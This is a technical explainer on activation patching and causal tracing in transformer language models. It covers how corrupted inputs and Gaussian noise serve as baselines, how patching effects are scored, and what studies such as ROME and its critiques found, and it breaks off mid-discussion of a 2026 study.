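# Corrupted inputs as baselines in activation patching and causal tracing of language models

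## What a patching experiment measures and why it needs a corrupted input

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given answer. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies some intermediate values from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer shifts. The *clean input* is a normal prompt, on which the model gives the answer under study. The *corrupted input* is a damaged or altered version of that prompt, on which the model no longer favours that answer. The corrupted run usually serves as the *baseline* against which the experimenter measures an effect, so every result depends on the choice of corruption.

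*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique. Other researchers use some of these names only for particular variants.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and from there every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions: a head computes a weight for every position up to its own and copies across a weighted mix of their contents. (Researchers say that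 a head "attends to" the positions with large weights.) The MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small network that transforms the contents of one position without drawing on the others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the state h at position i after layer l as a sum:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention output + MLP output

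Both outputs are those of layer l at position i. Because the contributions simply add up, an experimenter can take out one term and put another in its place.

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities for the next token. An *activation* is any intermediate value the model computes, such as the output of one head or the whole residual stream at one position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this literature studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in total.

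### Three runs on two landmarks

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with a pair of landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. The answer is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output, which now favours "Rome".
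3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen component the experimenter overwrites the activation with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. All later computation proceeds from the altered value without further interference.

If the patch raises the model's score for "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, and later parts of the model used it. The experimenter repeats the patched run for each component to map the effects across layers and positions. A patch to the residual stream copies everything the earlier layers wrote at that position, so a large effect can mark a place that information passes through rather than the place where the model computes it.

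The clean run alone could not produce such a map, because overwriting an activation with its own saved value changes nothing. The experimenter needs a different value, preferably one that differs for a known reason. Swapping the landmark provides one. Meng and colleagues instead added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, and this is the version of the experiment most often called causal tracing. The experimenter can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

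### Scoring a patch

Let M be some measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. Three quantities then describe the experiment:

total effect = M(clean) − M(corrupted)

indirect effect = M(patched) − M(corrupted)

normalised score = indirect effect ÷ total effect

The total effect is the damage the corruption causes. The indirect effect is the part of that damage that one patch repairs. The normalised score is the indirect effect as a fraction of the total effect, so it is 0 if the patch repairs nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. The score can fall below 0 when the patched component works against the right answer, and it can also exceed 1.

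Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, gave an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, a little under half of the total. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same three runs and arithmetic to models that fill in masked tokens, and reports recovery on a scale from 0 to 100%.

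What M should be is a separate decision, and three choices dominate.

*Probability* is the share that the model assigns to the right answer, here P(Paris).

*Logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specified wrong one, here Paris minus Rome.

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares whole output distributions. For a clean distribution P and another distribution Q, it is the sum, over all tokens t, of P(t) × log[P(t) ÷ Q(t)], which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The effect of a patch is how much it reduces this divergence.

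An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the three runs produce the logits below.

| Run | Paris logit | Rome logit | London logit | P(Paris) | Logit difference | KL divergence from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.02 | −4 | 3.79 |
| Patched | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.26 | −1 | 1.19 |
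| *Normalised score* | | | | *0.26* | *0.38* | *0.69* |

Measured by logit difference, the total effect is 4 − (−4) = 8 and the indirect effect is −1 − (−4) = 3, so the patch recovers 3/8, or 0.38, of the total effect. The same patch recovers a quarter of the effect by probability and more than two thirds by KL divergence. The probability result is low because Rome still has a higher logit than Paris after the patch, and this keeps the probability of Paris down. The KL result is high because KL divergence weights each token by its clean probability, nearly all of which is on Paris, and uses logarithms, so a rise in the probability of Paris from 2% to 26% counts heavily.

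Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and these additions affect the logits almost linearly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking a difference also cancels out the effect of any component that promotes city names in general. But a patch can raise the score just by damaging the output. In the example above, a patch that made all three logits equal would bring the logit difference to 0, halfway between −4 and 4, and would score 0.5 without carrying any information about the Eiffel Tower. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the probability of "Paris" would stay close to zero under such a patch, which would reveal the damage.

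KL divergence doesn't require a specified wrong answer, and it registers any departure from the clean output, in either direction, including changes that don't interest the experimenter. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing all of these measures, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any single measure.

### From drug trials to language models

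The terms total effect and indirect effect come from causal mediation analysis, a method in statistics for separating the routes by which a cause acts. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, discusses a drug that gives patients a headache. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, and aspirin may have its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between treatment and no treatment. To isolate the part that runs through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from everyone while each patient takes as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment. Any improvement must then be due to the aspirin. With x for treatment, x* for the reference condition of no treatment, Z for aspirin intake, Y for recovery and E for the average over patients:

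total effect = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]

indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

If x is the Eiffel Tower prompt, x* the Colosseum prompt, Z an activation and Y the measure of the answer, then the second line is, term for term, the patched run minus the corrupted run.

This indirect effect is hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient at the same time with and without the drug. Language models don't have this problem, because an experimenter can rerun them on any input and set any activation. Pearl also showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems but need not in nonlinear ones, such as transformers. The scores of different components therefore need not sum to 1, and it is a mistake to read a patching map as showing each component's share of the credit.

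Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), using gender bias as their case study. They were dissatisfied with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. Researchers can test whether it does by intervening on the activations.

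Vig and colleagues first intervened by swapping a word in the prompt. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Because the raw ratios varied so much between prompts, they defined the total effect as a proportional change, here 13.1/0.14 − 1 = 92.6. Their effects are thus not on the same scale as the differences in the formulas above. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". For attention heads, they used longer sentences about two people and swapped "she" for "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 well-chosen heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

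### What the comparison input decides

Pearl's definition requires x*. "The effect of this attention head" is incomplete without a reference input, just as "taller" is incomplete without a "than". In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) assume a distribution over pairs of inputs and formally define a component's contribution as the size of the average change in the measure when its value on the reference input replaces its value on the clean one. A component's contribution therefore depends on which pairs are used.

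Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of prompt pair determines which parts of the model patching identifies. If one prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies the parts that represent the language of the sentence, and may leave the recall of the fact unchanged. If the answer to one prompt is the city and the answer to the other is the country, patching identifies the parts that select which attribute to retrieve.

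A patch can therefore reveal only what differs between the two runs. If a component has the same activation in both, patching it changes nothing and the score is zero, however heavily the model relies on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the next word should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

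Because of that selectivity, experimenters want a closely matched pair of inputs that differ only in the property of interest. But a zero on a patching map can then mean either that the component plays no part in the task or that it plays the same part on both inputs. Distinguishing between these requires another corrupted input.

### The tasks

Zhang and Nanda compared ways of corrupting inputs on five tasks, all of which came from earlier studies.

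In *factual recall*, a model completes a statement about a named subject, for example by adding "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". Meng and colleagues proposed, based on their causal traces, that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve the fact while the model processes the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda treated this as a hypothesis to retest.

*Indirect object identification* (IOI) comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, once. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven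 classes, of which these four come up most often:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second mention of the subject. They attend to the first mention and write a signal that the name is a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last position in the sentence. They attend to the second mention of the subject and steer the name movers away from both mentions.
- Name mover heads, also at the last position, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.
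- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name to which they attend, and so work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction and limits the cost of confident mistakes in training.

Induction heads do the same job as the duplicate token heads in a different way, and backup name movers take over when an experimenter disables the regular name movers. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero. For example, 9.9 is a name mover and 10.7 is a negative name mover.

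*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". In this *greater-than* task, any two digits above 32 make a valid ending. The measure is the total probability of all valid years minus that of all invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on it. In the comparison input, the start year ends in "01", which pushes the model towards years that are too early for the original sentence. Like Wang and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues relied mainly on path patching, a narrower form of activation patching in which the copied value reaches only chosen later components.

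In *docstring completion*, the model continues the documentation text inside a Python function with the name of the function's next argument. The original work on this task used a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. In the *arithmetic* task, the model has to supply the result of a simple calculation. This task goes back to *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), which also used causal mediation analysis.

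Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out such a task, typically by patching them one after another and keeping those with large effects. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates each connection's effect instead of measuring it in a separate run. It multiplies the difference between the connection's corrupted and clean values by the gradient of the measure (the rate at which the measure responds to small changes in that value). This scores every connection at once with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The estimates can be inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with true patching scores (R² = 0.27). *Circuit Stability Characterizes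 Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a later variant that takes gradients at several points between the two inputs, and its estimates match true patching more closely. Both versions use the corrupted value in their formula, so they depend on the choice of corrupted input, as actual patching does.

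## Adding Gaussian noise to token embeddings

In causal tracing, the clean and corrupted runs process the same text and differ only in the noise added to the subject's embeddings. Arora (2023) reproduces the experiment on GPT-2 XL in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%. Adding noise to the four tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 2.6%, and no token gets more than 3.3%. The noise hides which landmark the sentence is about, but the ten most likely tokens still all look like the beginnings of North American city names, including "Los", "San", "Toronto" and "Chicago", presumably because "is in downtown" is intact.

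### The procedure

Meng and colleagues carried out the experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, in five steps.

1. They collected facts that the model knows. They let it continue prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 factual statements that they had built, and kept the texts in which it named the right answer before any other capitalised word. They cut each text just before the answer and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts.
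2. In the clean run, they saved the residual stream at every position and layer, along with the outputs of the MLP and attention layers.
3. In the corrupted run, they replaced the embedding h(i, 0) of every subject token i with h(i, 0) + ε. Each number in ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ν = 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a sample of text.
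4. In the restored run, they kept the noise and overwrote the residual stream with its clean value at one position and one layer, taking every position and layer in turn.
5. They repeated the process for each prompt with ten different samples of noise.

For the MLP and attention layers, they changed the fourth step to restore the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once, from four below the chosen layer to five above it, because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. They shortened this window where it would have extended past the first or last layer of the model.

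Meng and colleagues write the noise as N(0; ν), where ν is the standard deviation, although the second entry in this notation is usually the variance. An early version of the paper gives ν = 0.1 for GPT-2 XL. Reading this as a variance would give noise with a standard deviation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32, more than three times the intended value.

### How much noise "three standard deviations" is

Suppose one coordinate of the embeddings varies across tokens with variance σ². Independent noise with standard deviation 3σ adds 9σ², for a total of 10σ², so only a tenth of the variance in the corrupted coordinate comes from the original token. The corrupted embedding still contains information about that token, and how much of it the model can use depends on the strength of the noise.

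The absolute size of the noise differs between models because their embeddings differ in scale. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Values vary even for GPT-2 XL. Arora uses 0.135 in code and describes this, too, as three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.094 and cites Meng and colleagues for it. This is close to the 0.1 for GPT-2 XL, but most of the paper's experiments are on GPT-J, where it would be nearly four times the noise that Meng and colleagues used.

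The factor of three is still in use in 2026. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adopts it, and so do Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. But the studies don't multiply the same σ by three:

| Study | Models | Noise | Source of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | 3σ | tokens sampled from a body of text |
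| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | LLaDA, Dream and comparison models | 3σ | embeddings of subject tokens |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral-8x7B | 3σ | the whole embedding matrix |

Computing σ from a sample of text gives common tokens more weight than computing it from the embedding matrix, which contains each token once. If rare tokens have larger or smaller embeddings than common ones, "3σ" will be a different amount of noise in studies that compute σ differently. A replication therefore needs both the value of σ and how it was computed.

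### What the traces showed

Over the 1,000 prompts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, which is the total effect of 18.6 points given earlier. The main indirect effects are listed below in percentage points. The last is the restored probability of 16.5% that Meng and colleagues report, minus the 8.47% under corruption.

| Restored activations | Position | Indirect effect |
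|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | last subject token | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP layers around layer 17 | last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention layers | last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention layers around layer 32 | last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

In the appendix, Meng and colleagues write that restoring layer 15 raises the probability to 15.0% on average, which conflicts with the 8.7-point gain in the first row. A rise to 15.0% is a gain of 15.0 − 8.47 = 6.5 points, whereas a gain of 8.7 points would bring the probability to about 17.2%. They also give 15.0% for the best window of MLP layers, where it agrees with the reported gain of 6.6 points. The most likely explanation seems to be that they copied the MLP figure into the wrong place. The discrepancy matters somewhat because 8.7 points is 47% of the total effect and 6.5 points is 35%.

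The large effect of attention at the end of the prompt was no surprise, since the model has to bring the answer to that position before it can output it. The new finding was the earlier site, at the last token of the subject, where the MLP layers had four times the effect of attention. (The windows flatter both numbers, as later comparisons with smaller windows showed.)

Meng and colleagues then tested the role of the MLP layers. They restored a state at the last subject token, but froze all the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Restoring an early state therefore helps only if later MLP layers can process it, and by the higher layers that processing is done. This experiment is stronger evidence than the map of indirect effects alone for their claim that the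 middle MLP layers retrieve facts, because it tests how the restored information reaches the answer. The experiment still relies on the same baseline, since the frozen values come from the corrupted run.

Results vary considerably between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, higher than at any fixed layer. Some of that gain must come from choosing the layer after seeing the results, but individual traces also show real exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the important token is "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it is "Mitsubishi". In one low-confidence trace, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict that the person played the piano based on the word "performing" in the prompt.

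GPT-J gave a similar map, with a stronger contribution from attention in the first layers at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model with 28 layers has to gather the parts of a name in fewer steps than one with 48.

### Checks with other kinds of noise

The last subject token is also the last token to receive noise, so it might stand out simply because every token after it is clean. To test this, Meng and colleagues added noise to one more token after the subject. The MLP layers at the last subject token still had a pronounced effect, which is good evidence against that explanation, at least when the noise extends one token further.

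They also changed the distribution of the noise. In one variant, they drew it from a multivariate normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, so that its coordinates were correlated in the same way as those of the embeddings. In another, they drew each number uniformly from the range between −3σ and 3σ. Both variants did enough damage for tracing, but less than the standard noise.

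That difference in damage would be expected from the standard deviations of the noise. A uniform distribution from −a to a has a standard deviation of a/√3, so the uniform noise had a standard deviation of about 1.73σ instead of 3σ. Noise with the covariance of real embeddings has a spread of about 1σ. Both variants therefore changed the strength of the noise as well as its shape, so the smaller total effects are weak evidence about the role of shape.

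The checks show that causal tracing doesn't depend on one particular Gaussian distribution, but they don't show whether the map would look the same with a baseline other than noise. Adding noise to a real word's embedding can give a vector that corresponds to no word, even when the noise has the statistics of real embeddings. Every variant damaged the subject's embeddings instead of replacing the subject with another. Later studies that did replace the subject found a weaker peak in the middle MLP layers.

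### Why researchers use noise

Meng and colleagues used noise for their averages over 1,000 facts, but they don't explain why they preferred it to activations from another sentence, which they also used. In the early version of their paper, they copied activations from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, and copying a single state could change the predicted sport from basketball to soccer.

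Corrupting a large dataset is much easier with noise than with substitute names. CounterFact has 20,391 different subjects. To replace each one, an experimenter would have to find a name with the same number of tokens and a different answer, fit it into the same sentence, and check that the model also gets the second fact right. Noise works on a subject of any length and, as Arora puts it, "without reference to any other input", so a short script can corrupt the whole dataset.

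Noise also doesn't introduce a competing answer. The Colosseum prompt pushes the model towards "Rome", while the noised Space Needle prompt spreads the probability over many cities. This suits a measure like the probability of the right answer, but logit difference needs a wrong answer to subtract, and noise doesn't supply an obvious one. Lu and colleagues used the false answer that CounterFact supplies for each statement. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they compared the logits of "Virginia" and "Milan", although nothing in the noised input favours Milan.

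Lu and colleagues used only facts with single-token answers and sufficient margins in the clean and noised runs. To find 256 usable CounterFact records, they screened 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. Their results, like those of Meng and colleagues, describe facts that a model recalls well enough for the experiment to work.

### Two recent applications

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used noise to test whether the site Meng and colleagues found is specific to models that write from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each position can draw on the whole text, including what comes after it. The study compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with two left-to-right models of matching size and depth. The comparison between Dream and its counterpart, Qwen2.5, was especially close because Dream's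 developers had started from Qwen2.5's weights.

All four models showed an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the early and middle MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. In the diffusion models the early peak was weaker and more spread out. Confident answers tend to give sharper traces, but lower confidence doesn't explain this difference, because it remained when the researchers compared only facts with similar clean probabilities. The study extends the original finding to newer models and a different training method, again with noise on the subject.

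Lu and colleagues traced facts in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP in a layer with many parallel networks, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8. Lu and colleagues first restored the clean output of a whole layer of experts in a noised run, then the contribution of one expert. They used 128 facts to choose the layers and experts and tested those choices on 128 other facts.

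In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average, and a single expert in that layer accounted for 0.463, about half. In Mixtral, restoring the best layer from the first set raised it by 0.457, but the selected expert contributed only 0.099, less than other active experts in that layer. The pair of experts that the router had selected did better than other pairs. A layer's effect can therefore come largely from one expert or only from several together.

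Lu and colleagues tested whether a clean activation helps a noised run merely because it is undamaged, whatever fact it carries. They patched the Qwen3 expert with its contribution from a different fact. The logit difference fell by 0.032, whereas it rose by 0.463 with the matching fact. For this expert, the patch therefore worked because of its content. All these patches were at the last position of the prompt, so the control does not test the early site at the subject. Lu and colleagues also used only one noise sample per fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had used ten.

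### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues used their traces to design ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing facts in a model. ROME alters one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the internal representation of the subject produces a new answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They tried the method at different positions and layers of GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last subject token, and edits carried over to reworded prompts best at layer 18, next to the peak of the MLP traces at layer 17. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

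Hase and colleagues asked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, then an edit to a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, computed for each the share of the lost probability that five restored MLP layers recovered, and then edited the facts with ROME at one layer after another. They scored each edit as

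rewrite score = [P(new answer after edit) − P(new answer before)] ÷ [1 − P(new answer before)]

which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Edits in layers 4 to 9, the usual range, succeeded even though many facts had their strongest traces outside those layers.

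One reason for caution is that ROME nearly always succeeds by this measure. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on reworded prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%, so tracing explained very little even when there was plenty of variation left to explain.

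Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts editing success poorly because facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the right place. For the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect still improved the prediction by only 0.2 percentage points. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, another dataset, and windows of ten layers. The GPT-2 XL result makes it unlikely that an unusually strong noise setting for GPT-J produced the finding.

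Hase and colleagues' own explanation is that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. Tracing shows where information about the answer is present as the model processes a prompt. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, regardless of where the model normally retrieves the fact. They still consider causal tracing informative and accept that it helped identify the last subject token as the best position to edit on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* follows the practical advice by using tracing to study recall but choosing which layers to edit by trying them. The best layers only partly overlap with the traced site.

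The objection is therefore mainly about editing. A tracing map could be entirely right about where information flows and still be a poor guide to which weights to change. Likewise, ROME's success at the middle layers only weakly supports the map, because ROME also succeeds at layers where tracing finds only weak effects.

Two of the experiments bear on the baseline. In the first, Hase and colleagues replaced the noise with a different intervention, setting MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in an otherwise clean run. The resulting effects predicted edit success no better, so the poor prediction isn't specific to Gaussian noise. In the second, they varied the editing task. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the true one, strengthening it, and training the model to give whatever answer the noised prompt had produced. They also edited the model to give the true answer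 *while the subject was noised*, the same condition as in tracing. Tracing helped noticeably only in this last task, and only when they edited by ordinary fine-tuning under a limit on the size of the change. There it added up to 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noised input. The effect is small, but it fits the view that a trace describes recovery from noise better than it describes the model's behaviour on an undamaged prompt.

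## How noise strength and random draws change the result

Meng and colleagues set the convention of using three standard deviations of noise, but experimenters can choose a different noise factor. The factor affects how much information about the subject the model can still use. Even at a fixed factor, each random draw produces a slightly different corrupted run, and therefore a slightly different baseline.

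### What the noise does to an embedding

A calculation on an idealised embedding shows what the factor controls. It is plain geometry, not a measurement of any real model. Suppose an embedding has d coordinates that vary independently across tokens, all with the same standard deviation σ. Let x be the embedding of the original token minus the average embedding, and let ε be noise with standard deviation kσ in each coordinate. When d is large, squared lengths stay close to their averages:

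|x|² ≈ dσ²

|ε|² ≈ k²dσ²

x·ε ≈ 0, compared with the squared lengths

The noised vector x + ε is therefore √(1 + k²) times as far from the average embedding as a typical token is. Its cosine with x, which would be 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 1/√(1 + k²). This is 0.71 at k = 1 and 0.32 at k = 3.

A cosine of 0.32 sounds as if little of the token were left, but in a space of many dimensions it is plenty. GPT-2 XL has d = 1,600. At k = 3, the noised vector is about 3√d σ = 120σ from its own token and about √11 √d σ = 133σ from any other. Another token y comes closer only if the noise happens to point strongly towards it, by more than

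|x − y| ÷ (2kσ)

standard deviations. For two typical tokens |x − y| is √(2d) σ, or 57σ, so the threshold is 9.4 standard deviations. The chance of that is below one in 10²⁰ for any single competitor. The original token is thus still the nearest one, practically without exception.

| Noise factor k | Distance from average, relative to a typical token | Cosine with original | Expected number of other tokens that lie nearer, out of 50,000 |
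|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 0.14 | about 1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.10 | about 120 |

So noise at three standard deviations makes the token hard for the model to read but doesn't erase its identity. A nearest-token search can still identify the token because it combines evidence from all 1,600 coordinates. An attention head or a neuron reads the embedding through far fewer directions, and along each one the noise has three times the spread of the token embeddings (3σ against σ). GPT-2 also rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP layer, which cuts the original token's contribution to roughly a third of its usual size.

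Misreading Meng and colleagues' ν = 0.1 as a variance gives a factor of about 9.5. The table shows that at this factor, dozens of wrong tokens lie nearer than the right one.

Real embeddings differ from the idealisation in ways that change the effect of noise. Related words tend to have similar embeddings. If a token has a neighbour at a tenth of the typical distance, the threshold at k = 3 falls from 9.4 standard deviations to 0.94, and the noised embedding ends up nearer to the neighbour than to the original about 17% of the time. The same noise also does more damage to tokens with short embeddings. At half the typical length, k = 3 does as much damage as k = 6 does at the typical length. If embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, the noise is comparatively weak along those directions, so a model that uses them would be less affected than the calculation suggests. The same factor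 can therefore damage some subjects more than others, even within one model.

### Weak noise and models that recover

If the noise is too weak, the model still gives the right answer and there is nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda warn in a footnote that this can happen with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, and they credit the observation to Zhang and Nanda. But Zhang and Nanda set their noise at three standard deviations and don't vary it in their main comparisons on factual recall and IOI. The footnote gives no figures either, so it is unclear where the claim comes from and how much weaker the noise would have to be.

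The claim is still plausible. Moving from k = 3 to k = 2.5 raises the cosine only from 0.32 to 0.37, so the geometry alone would not produce a sudden recovery just below k = 3. Such a recovery would have to come from the way later layers respond to a gradually clearer signal.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from inputs with deleted, replaced or misspelled words and numbers, rather than noise on embeddings. In the more controlled half of the study, they trained small transformers without MLP layers only on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted part of each sequence and asked the models for the next number. The larger model, with 10 layers, still answered correctly half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted.

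To see where the repair happens, Garg and Beck copied clean activations into the corrupted run. They patched damaged and undamaged positions separately and measured the average change per position in the logit of the right answer. At the first layer, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching an undamaged position had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift on question-answering tasks, though its depth varied with the task. Attention spreads the effects of the damage, and of its repair, to undamaged positions.

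A map from a weakly corrupted run may therefore mix the route by which the model normally recalls the answer with the route by which it compensates for missing input. It is uncertain how far this applies to Gaussian noise. A number sequence is redundant, so a model can infer a damaged term from its neighbours. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", little besides the name points to "Seattle", so the model would have to recover the answer mostly from what the noise leaves of the name.

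Garg and Beck also tested whether the effect of corruption scales with its strength. They took the difference between the corrupted and clean activations at the final position, added a fraction of it to the clean activation, and compared the resulting change in the logit with the change the gradient predicts. At a quarter of the full difference, the prediction was close whether or not the model had recovered on that input. At the full difference, the errors were much larger, and they were about four to eight times as large on inputs where the model failed as on inputs where it recovered. When corruption is strong enough to break the answer, its effects therefore don't scale in proportion to its strength, so it is unsafe to extrapolate from one noise level to another.

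### Small total effects and the normalised score

Weak noise can also make the normalised score unreliable. If the model partly recovers the right answer despite the noise, the total effect is small. The normalised score divides the indirect effect by the total effect, so a small error in the indirect effect can then cause a large error in the score. Suppose the indirect effect has an error of 0.01 in probability. If the corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.40, the score shifts by only 0.01/0.40 = 0.025. If the corruption lowered it by 0.02, the score shifts by 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, enough to make a component that does nothing appear to repair half the damage.

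Errors in the total effect also distort the score. If the true indirect effect is 0.01 and the true total effect is 0.02, but the experimenter knows the total effect only to within 0.01, the score could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran into this with real data. They studied whether language models notice impossible statistics when they weigh conflicting sources. In one scenario, an analyst in a workplace chat reports a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample size, and the model has to give its own estimate. To trace how the analyst's presentation influences the estimate in Qwen3 32B, they noised the embeddings of the presentation at three standard deviations, averaged over ten draws, and restored clean activations layer by layer. Their measure was the expected first digit of the model's estimate:

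E = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

and their recovery score was the normalised score, with E as the measure.

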